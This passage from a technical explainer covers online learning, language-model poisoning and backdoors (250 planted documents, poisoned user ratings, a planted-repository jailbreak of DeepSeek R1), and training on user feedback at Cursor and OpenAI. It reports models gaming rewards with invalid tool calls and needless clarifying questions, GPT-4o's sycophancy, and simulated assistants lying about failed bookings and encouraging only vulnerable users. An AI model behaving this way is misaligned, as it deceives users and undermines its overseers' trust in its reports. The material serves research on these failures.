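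A site that never shows pop-ups earns 500,000 over a million rounds, and no fixed choice would have earned more. Its ordinary regret is still 500,000, because ordinary regret compares its earnings with what it would have earned by showing pop-ups to the same readers, who came because the pages had none. To keep ordinary regret low, the site must show a pop-up nearly every time readers return. It then earns at most about 333,000, so its policy regret is at least about 167,000.

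The conflict disappears if both sides pursue their own goals with stable algorithms that have low ordinary regret, because both then have low policy regret too. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the other side's last m actions changes its behaviour only slightly in total over the game. For several standard algorithms, policy regret is of order m√T without any blocks. But the rival in this result takes over only for the last m rounds before each comparison, so effects that build up over a longer period don't count.

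Both sides can have low regret and still do badly. In the version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma used by Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, two players who minimise ordinary regret end up betraying each other and earn 0.2 per round. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, they earn 0.6. Yet tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret, because that measure assumes the other player's moves would have stayed the same, in which case betrayal would always have earned more. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore compare the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play, and take into account how the opponent would have responded to them. By that measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret.

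More recent work covers Markov games, in which both sides' actions also change the situation, as in a conversation with several turns. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that bounded memory is not enough in these games. Users must also follow a fixed reaction rule and respond similarly to similar policies, where a policy is the learner's plan for every situation. If users don't respond similarly, the learner may have to try each policy separately, and with two actions, ten situations and ten turns, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

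*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the learner sees only part of the situation, and proves that no learner can improve on this order. The algorithm keeps all descriptions of the world and its users that fit the data well, and picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable one. It uses that policy for a period whose maximum length doubles each time, and discards the first m − 1 conversations of each period, when users still remember the previous policy. The period ends early if the data contradict the chosen description, because a bad choice could otherwise run for a constant share of all conversations.

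Over a million conversations, the schedule changes the policy only about 20 times, plus any early stops, so waiting for users to forget takes up few of the conversations. If memory fades by a factor of 0.9 per conversation, the algorithm discards about 145 conversations after each change. The rate can beat T^(2/3) because the users' reaction rule never changes and the learner can discover it, whereas the losses in the construction by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues vary without following any rule that could be learned.

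Arora's method is far from one-pass SGD, however, because it refits its description to all stored data after every conversation it keeps. Choosing the best policy is also PSPACE-complete in general, even for a learner that knows exactly how its users react, so an efficient algorithm for large problems is unlikely to exist.

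## A few poisoned texts in a language model's training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is not convex in the parameters, so the regret bound does not apply, nor do the bounds on excess risk and contamination that follow from it.

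### A small average gradient

With a fixed source, SGD still has a guarantee for such losses, though a much weaker one. Suppose that the gradient ∇F of the risk changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. One training step then changes the risk by

F(wₜ₊₁) − F(wₜ) ≤ −η ∇F(wₜ)·gₜ + Lη²‖gₜ‖²/2,

where gₜ is the gradient on a single example. If that example is a fresh draw from the owner's population, gₜ equals ∇F(wₜ) on average, with some variance σ². For step sizes up to 1/L, the expected risk therefore falls by at least η‖∇F(wₜ)‖²/2 per step, apart from a noise term of Lη²σ²/2. The risk can't keep falling forever. If the first model's risk is Δ above the lowest possible, adding up T steps gives

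average of E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

For large T, the best step size makes the right-hand side 2σ√(2LΔ/T). The typical length of the gradient shrinks like T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples. This proof uses the fixed source in the same two places as the convex proof.

A small gradient means only that small changes to the parameters barely affect the average loss. The model may be the best one available, but it may also be on a plateau or at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The guarantee also doesn't determine what the model does on any particular input.

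The rating website illustrates this last gap. Suppose it shows one estimate, w, to ordinary visitors and a separate estimate, v, to anyone who types a certain code word. Honest visitors never type it, so v has no effect on the risk, and the risk's gradient with respect to v is always zero. An attacker sends 250 ratings of 1 along with the code word. At a step size of 0.01, v moves from 0 to 0.92, whether there are ten thousand or ten million other ratings. The loss here is convex, so even the stronger guarantees for convex losses would not rule out this attack.

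### 250 documents among billions of tokens

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's success rate, which measures how reliably the trigger works, from the model's clean performance, which measures how well the model does on ordinary inputs. An attacker usually wants both to be high.

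Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the main experiments on how many texts such an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they first studied pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from text gathered largely from the public web. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. Under that assumption, an attacker would need to write more text to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

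The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens, so that a successful attack would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

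| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a text whose every token had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. In the runs with 500 documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

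The number of poisoned texts mattered more than their share of the data for other behaviours too. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and a batch with many poisoned texts uses them all in one step.

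Their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo are closest to one-pass SGD, because training used one example per step and never repeated any. These tests used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining. The model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the same switch to German, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the curve the researchers fitted to these results, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number needed by only about five.

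The step size made a bigger difference. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough to raise the success rate above 80% at the largest step size tested, but 90 were needed when the steps were 16 times smaller. Larger steps also increased the influence of the burst of identical ratings described earlier.

### Why the average loss stays intact

These results are consistent with the earlier bounds on contamination. For convex losses, the bound by van Erven and colleagues contains a term of 12DGε that more data can't remove. At the poisoned share in the table's last row, this term would be about 0.00008 for the rating website. So little text would also barely change a language model's average loss. Even if the loss on every poisoned token were 10 higher than necessary, the average over the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would rise by only 0.000016.

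A backdoor can succeed while barely changing the average loss. If one honest text in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that text by 1, the excess risk rises by one millionth. A bound on excess risk can rule out this backdoor only if it is below one millionth. At the convex rate of DG/√T with DG = 4, this takes 16 trillion examples from a fixed source. If honest texts never contain the trigger, the backdoor adds no excess risk, so no number of examples is enough to rule it out this way.

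Scores on standard benchmarks are also averages. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Pythia on five batches of poisoned texts near the end of its pretraining, then tested it on eight common benchmarks. No score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. They did not run these benchmarks on the models with 250 poisoned documents.

The website example also suggests why the number of poisoned texts can matter more than their share of the training data. In the earlier attack on an average, honest ratings pulled the estimate back, so an attacker who wrote 1% of the ratings could hold it only 0.01 away from the honest mean. Honest visitors don't type the code word, so nothing pulls v back. If they typed it as often as the attacker and their ratings averaged 0, v would settle around ½ however long the attack went on. The effect depends on the attacker's share of the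 examples that contain the trigger, which was practically 100% in these experiments.

Unlike the website, a neural network uses the same parameters for all texts, so training on clean text can gradually remove a backdoor. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. In an experiment with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

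Targeted training removed backdoors faster. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it switch to German, then trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. This method requires knowing which behaviour to train against, so an owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor couldn't use it.

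The researchers did not test whether the 250-document backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Anthropic likewise limits the finding to simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. The largest model the researchers pretrained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so it is an extrapolation to say that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at the size of those leading models.

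### From planted documents to user ratings

The researchers put the poisoned texts into the datasets themselves. An outsider would have to publish texts and hope that a developer collects them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report one such case. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed texts in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on them, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. The paper cites an account that Pliny co-wrote.

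Users of a deployed chatbot can influence its training more directly if the owner trains it on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and give the model's replies a thumbs up or down. The owner periodically trains the model to give well-rated replies more often. All users share the same parameters, so one person's ratings can change the answers everyone gets.

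Neither condition for converting regret into risk holds here. The current model generates part of each training example, so the example depends on the model, and the attacker's prompts and ratings come from a different population than the one the owner cares about.

Hillel and colleagues simulated such an attack on Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 ratings in the training data, 200 came from the simulated attacker. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for honest users. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions without any of the attacker's prompts.

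- The model chose a false statement about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. A weaker version of the attack reached 51%.
- It chose false financial news 81% of the time. Without poisoned ratings, it did so 34% of the time.
- It preferred program code that skips a standard security check in 53% of cases.

The attack had less effect when the model had to write its own answers. The model produced the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it went back to its original answers on the invented animal and the false news. It still did so with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them from the attacker. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, 16% of the answers contained false claims. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that conflicts with what it has already learned.

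The result also depends on the training method. With a second common method for learning from ratings, they report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% in written answers. They call this comparable to the first method, but the effect is much weaker than the 65% above.

The number of false ratings again seemed to matter more than their share. The model still chose the false news 73% of the time when 100 false ratings were mixed with 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all push the parameters in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push roughly at right angles to it and so cancel little of their effect. The website's separate estimate v is the extreme case of this.

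But a share of 1% is about 6,000 times the share of poisoned text in the largest pretraining run. A popular chatbot might collect millions of ratings between updates, and the experiments don't show whether 100 false ratings would still work among that many. The experiments also didn't include any commercial product, where the owner may filter out suspicious ratings before training. The attack barely changed a model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so that kind of test would not reveal it.

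Some chat models learn during a conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that when an attacker chose the messages, turning this learning on raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 13 percentage points across four open models.

### A bound on what bad raters can change

A model's owner can use ratings but limit how much information each round of ratings passes to the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, BBoxER, which improves a trained model without computing gradients. In the simplest form of BBoxER, each round has three steps.

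1. The algorithm proposes a random change to a small part of the model's parameters.
2. Each of s raters compares the changed model with the best one so far. Test questions with known answers can take the raters' place.
3. The majority decides which model to keep. The algorithm receives only this decision.

Suppose that m bad raters vote however they like in each of b rounds. They can reverse a decision only if the vote would otherwise have been within m votes of a tie, which leaves 2m + 1 possible vote counts. The chance of any one of these counts is greatest when honest raters are evenly split, and it is then at most about 2/√(2πs). Adding up the rounds gives

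P(the final model changes) ≤ 2b(2m + 1)/√(2πs).

Labiad and colleagues state a bound half as large because their proof uses 1/√(2πs) for the probability of a single count, which is too low. For example, if 100 raters are each equally likely to choose either of two options, the probability of an exact tie is 8%, but their formula gives 4%.

Unlike a bound on average loss, this one covers rare inputs. If the bad votes don't reverse any decision, the final model is identical to the one honest votes would have produced, so it responds to every trigger in the same way. The attacker also can't write training text, because the votes only choose between changes the algorithm proposed.

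However, the bound is useful only with a very large number of raters. The main experiments used 7,473 school maths problems in place of raters and usually ran for 150 rounds or more. At 150 rounds, with one bad vote per round, the bound on the probability is about 4.2, or 2.1 in the published version. Both values are useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To get the bound down to 5%, the owner would need about 52 million votes in every round. A shorter run of ten rounds, with ten million votes per round and ten bad raters, is more realistic and also gives a bound of about 5%.

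These figures hold only if honest raters are always evenly split. If 55% of 7,473 honest raters prefer one model, that model gets on average 374 votes more than half, with a standard deviation of 43. A hundred bad votes would then change the result less than once in a billion rounds. Bad raters therefore have the most influence when the two models are about equally popular. Two equally popular models may still differ in safety on inputs that few raters try.

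The proof also treats the votes in each round as independent draws, which is reasonable if new users vote every time. But the experiments reused the same maths problems, so after the first round the proposed changes depended on answers to those problems. A second pass over the data creates the same difficulty for SGD.

This protection keeps the model from learning most of what it could from the data. A majority vote carries one bit of information, whereas a gradient for an eight-billion-parameter model has eight billion entries. The method also works poorly when it adjusts many parameters at once, so Labiad and colleagues changed at most about 266,000 of them. Every round requires a comparison on the whole dataset, which took around 30 seconds on 16 processors.

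The improvements were small. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, accuracy on new maths problems rose from 77.3% to 77.8% after 150 rounds and 78.6% after 300. In a separate comparison, five passes of ordinary fine-tuning produced a relative improvement of 7.9%, while 1,200 rounds of BBoxER, which took about ten hours of computing, produced 3.9%. Labiad and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for training a whole model, so the owner still needs gradients for pretraining, and the bound does not protect against a backdoor acquired during that stage.

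## Products that train language models on user reactions: Cursor and ChatGPT

The ratings in those experiments came from stored datasets and simulated attackers. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, trains models on its real users' reactions and releases each new version to them within hours. Its engineers have described how two of its training systems work, along with two failures. OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 and began withdrawing the resulting model four days after the rollout started.

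### Tab and the reward for suggesting nothing

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next in the editor. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, which happens more than 400 million times a day across all users. If it is confident enough, it displays a suggested edit, which the user accepts by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

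One way to achieve this is a separate filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) cites a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a logistic regression with 11 inputs and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trains the suggestion model itself by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, every action receives a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

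In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

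The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so on the same traffic users would accept about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected.

### Why the data must come from the current model

Let π(a) be the probability that the current model takes action a, and let r(a) be the average reward for that action. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions. Since the gradient of π is π times the gradient of ln π, the gradient of the expected reward is

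Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ln π(a).

This is an average over the model's own actions, so Cursor can estimate it by recording what the model suggested and whether the user accepted, without knowing how users decide. But the estimate is correct only if the recorded actions come from the version of the model that the step will update.

Suppose that in some situation the model shows either suggestion A, which users accept 75% of the time, or suggestion B, which they accept 65% of the time. The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, so training should favour A. Let a single parameter w set the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The current model shows A half the time, and an older version showed it 20% of the time.

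| Source of the data | Share of A in the data | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 0.025 |
| Older version | 20% | −0.11 |

With the older data, the next step would make the model show B more often because B is more common there. Weighting each example by the ratio of the two versions' probabilities would correct this, much as Google's click predictor gives extra weight to the queries it keeps. But the weights become very large for actions that the older version rarely took.

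Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users before it collects the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues say one such cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This restores the first of the two conditions for converting regret to risk. Given everything that happened before the release, the next batch is a fresh sample of how users react to the released model.

The method also accounts for more than the SGD in the earlier examples of loan applicants and drivers, which ignored the model's effect on its data. Tab's gradient includes the user's immediate reaction to a suggestion, because that reaction determines the reward. But since each suggestion has its own reward, the gradient treats the situations in which the model makes suggestions as fixed. It therefore doesn't account for people switching Tab off because of a run of poor suggestions.

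### Composer, with a new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, edits them and runs commands, often over many steps. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. Each training cycle has four steps.

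1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It adjusts all the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The first two measures come from ordinary use, so they include users who would never click a rating button.

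Detecting improvements this small takes a lot of data. If 80% of edits persisted before the change, a relative rise of 2.28% is 1.8 percentage points, and each group needs roughly 4,000 independent edits for that difference to reach two standard errors. If one five-hour cycle brought a hundredth of that improvement, the same test would need 10,000 times as many edits, or about 40 million in each group. Jackson and colleagues also describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches. They add that training on data from older versions of the model would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

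Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the tests, CursorBench, which takes its tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. Public benchmarks often leak into training data, and their tasks are smaller and more precisely worded than CursorBench's. In CursorBench, the median change is 181 lines of code and the median description is 390 characters. In two widely used public benchmarks, the median change is 7 to 10 lines and the median description is at least three times as long. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench, and its successor, Composer 2, scored 61.3%.

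Cursor also has separate tests for ambiguous requests, code quality, following instructions and interruptions by the user. One checks that the agent doesn't edit code when the user only asked a question. The opposite error, asking a question when the user wanted an edit, was one of the two failures Cursor reported.

### Avoiding the penalty instead of the mistake

Composer acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file. A call is invalid if the tool doesn't exist or the format is wrong. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

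A simplified reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure shows why this happened. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt earns −0.6 on average. An example with an invalid call is discarded, so it adds nothing to the gradient, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training on failed attempts makes further attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to one, invalid calls become more likely, even though they never appear in the training data. The owner would have preferred the attempt, since it sometimes succeeds.

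At Cursor, the model's own behaviour determined which examples were missing from training, whereas Google's engineers chose which examples their click predictor would skip. Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid tool calls as negative examples. If an invalid call is penalized as much as a failure, the model does better to attempt the task whenever it has any chance of success.

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward kept favouring questions however rarely the model edited, and the editing rate fell steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

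Tab has a similar rule by design, since showing nothing earns 0 and the engineers wanted fewer suggestions. A question from an agent is different because it takes up the user's time and leaves the work undone. Cursor wants the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise all of them.

In both failures, the optimisation worked but the reward differed from what the owner wanted. Let J be a model's measured reward and V its value to the owner, and suppose they differ by at most δ for every model. The model with the highest J then has a V within 2δ of the best possible. More data brings training closer to the highest J but does not change δ. For an invalid call on a hard task, J was 0 and V was −1, so δ was at least 1. The 2δ bound then covers the whole range from failure to success, so it guarantees nothing.

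Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and no one complains, whereas people who need working code will object. The researchers regard each attempt to cheat as a bug report for the training system. Their argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as they acknowledge, and users can object only to what they notice.

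Later versions of Composer support the comparison to simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools.

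For Composer 2.5, Cursor also addressed tool errors more directly. One wrong tool call among hundreds hardly affects the reward for the whole session. So Cursor inserted a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

### When users prefer the worse answer

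On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

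The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A weighted sum of rewards can behave this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 higher than a frank one on users' liking and 0.3 lower on the main signal. With a weight of 20% on liking and 80% on the main signal, the frank answer is ahead by 0.14. Raising the weight on liking to 30% looks harmless, because the frank answer is still ahead by 0.06. A second increase of the same size, to 40%, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training favours flattery wherever this comparison applies.

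Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test compared the two versions fairly, since it measured both on current users at the same time. But it measured users' short-term approval, which is close to what the new reward signal had increased. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. Cursor's argument that real users expose gaming also fails here, because the users giving the ratings preferred the flattering answers.

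OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.

### Targeting two per cent of users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported more extreme behaviour in simulations. The researchers started from Llama 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the new version to collect more conversations, so this loop also used fresh data.

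The model learned a different harmful strategy in each of four settings.

- Users in a therapy-like chat wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- Undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
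- Users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed hardly any of them except in the third setting.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. If encouragement raises the reward by 1 for these users and lowers it by 1 for everyone else, encouraging everyone lowers the average reward by 0.96, but encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02. The other users' ratings don't correct this behaviour because they concern different inputs. The same was true of the code word on the rating website, although here nobody intended an attack.

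The researchers tried using a second model to remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. In one variant, they used the removed conversations as negative examples, as Cursor did with invalid tool calls. No variant was best in every setting.

Mixing in ordinary safety data also helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the remaining harmful behaviour harder to detect. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when all users rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% did, the tests showed no difference at all from the original model.

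Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and they call the third setting unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real annotators led models to mislead the people who rated them. The GPT-4o update later showed that real users' ratings can help push a large commercial model towards flattery. It did not show that the model singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI found cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

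### Learning from experience without ratings

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft Research that works in rounds and uses no reward, so the model has no score to game. It is meant for situations where the user's environment returns only text, such as an error message.

1. The deployed model acts in users' environments, and the system records what happens.
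2. The model reads the records one after another and writes down general lessons.
3. A frozen copy of the model receives the lessons in its prompt and serves as the teacher. The student is the same model without the lessons. It writes replies to situations from the records, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.
4. The student replaces the deployed model, and the next round begins.

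The loss for each token is Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)), where π is the student's probability and τ is the teacher's. If the student gives one of two moves a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 90%, the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to zero when the student reaches 90%. The target therefore stays fixed within a round, and provoking a reaction from a user cannot lower the loss.

Dong and colleagues tested this only on two text games, without telling the model the rules. In one, the player crosses a 3 × 3 frozen lake with two holes. In the other, Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6 × 6 grid. A model with four billion parameters solved 7.5% of the Sokoban maps at first and 21.4% after one round. It solved only 7.8% when trained on the raw records instead of the lessons.

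Training on data from the current model helped here too. In the frozen lake game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% by learning from its own experience, but reached only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Training on the student's own replies also largely preserved its ability to follow unrelated instructions, while training on the teacher's replies reduced it.

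These games had clear rules and no dishonest players. In a real product, text from one user's environment could shape lessons that change the model for everyone, and false lessons would spread the same way as true ones. The experiments also had no release gate, since each round ran for a fixed number of steps and the next round started from its last version.

### What batches, gates and rollback restore

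All four systems depart from one-pass SGD, though to different degrees.

| System | Training signal | Main differences from one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Very large batches, with a release before each step |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Very large batches, and tests that can reject an update |
| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including thumbs ratings | Separate changes combined by hand into an occasional release |
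| Online Experiential Learning | Lessons from recorded sessions | Many steps per release towards a frozen teacher |

Tab is the closest. With a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, it can take 12 to 16 steps a day. If every request entered training, each step would average over 25 to 33 million of them. In the bound for non-convex losses from the previous section, a batch of n examples divides the noise term by n, which gives

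average of E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²/n.

With batches this large, the second term is tiny. The first shrinks only as the number of steps T grows, so doubling the number of users would hardly lower the bound, while doubling the number of releases would halve the first term. This is consistent with why Tab's engineers want to shorten their cycle further. But the bound assumes that F stays the same, which is false when users' habits change or when reactions build up over several versions.

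Averaging also doesn't remove systematic errors. The gap δ between reward and value is the same in a batch of billions of tokens as in a small one, and so is the share of dishonest ratings. The convergence results for users who react to a model don't help either, because they require a strongly convex loss as well as weak reactions. The model stays fixed between releases, but five hours is little time for users to forget an earlier version.

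A gate that compares each new version with the old one, on tasks from a population that doesn't change with the traffic, can partly make up for these missing guarantees. CursorBench takes its tasks from Cursor's own engineers. A gate can reject a harmful update regardless of what caused the harm, provided that the tests measure the harm and it is large enough to detect. OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy. A slow decline can also be too small to detect in any one update. If each version lowered the share of edits that persist by 0.02%, a comparison of ordinary size would miss it, but 144 versions in a month would add up to a drop of about 3%. Comparing each new version with one from a month earlier, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline much sooner.

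Repeated use also makes a test suite less reliable. If a company chooses among hundreds of versions by their scores on the same tasks, the chosen version depends on those tasks, much as a model starting a second pass already depends on its training examples. Cursor regularly replaces tasks in CursorBench, mainly to keep up with how people use the product. Tasks in the third edition involve more than twice as many lines and files as those in the first.

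Gates that use a language model as the judge can also fail to recognize improvements. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares models' revisions of faulty answers with and without users' comments. On real conversations, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without comments and 89% with them. When only the revision based on comments fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred that revision 34% of the time if the large model wrote it and 54% of the time if a smaller model did.

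These figures are uncertain, because another model decided which problems counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. On artificial errors, where agreement was good, the judge preferred the correct revision in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one. So such a gate can reject real improvements from users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the real comments should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest expressed personal wishes, such as a vegan version of a recipe, and such wishes don't share a single risk function.

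Rollback limits how long a bad version can do harm. It works well if releases are rare and the last good version is known, as with GPT-4o. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o four days after it began the release. In that time, Cursor could ship about 19 versions at one release every five hours. If a fault built up gradually over these versions, there would be no obvious version to return to. Restoring the parameters also doesn't undo what users did on the model's advice, or the effect on their trust.

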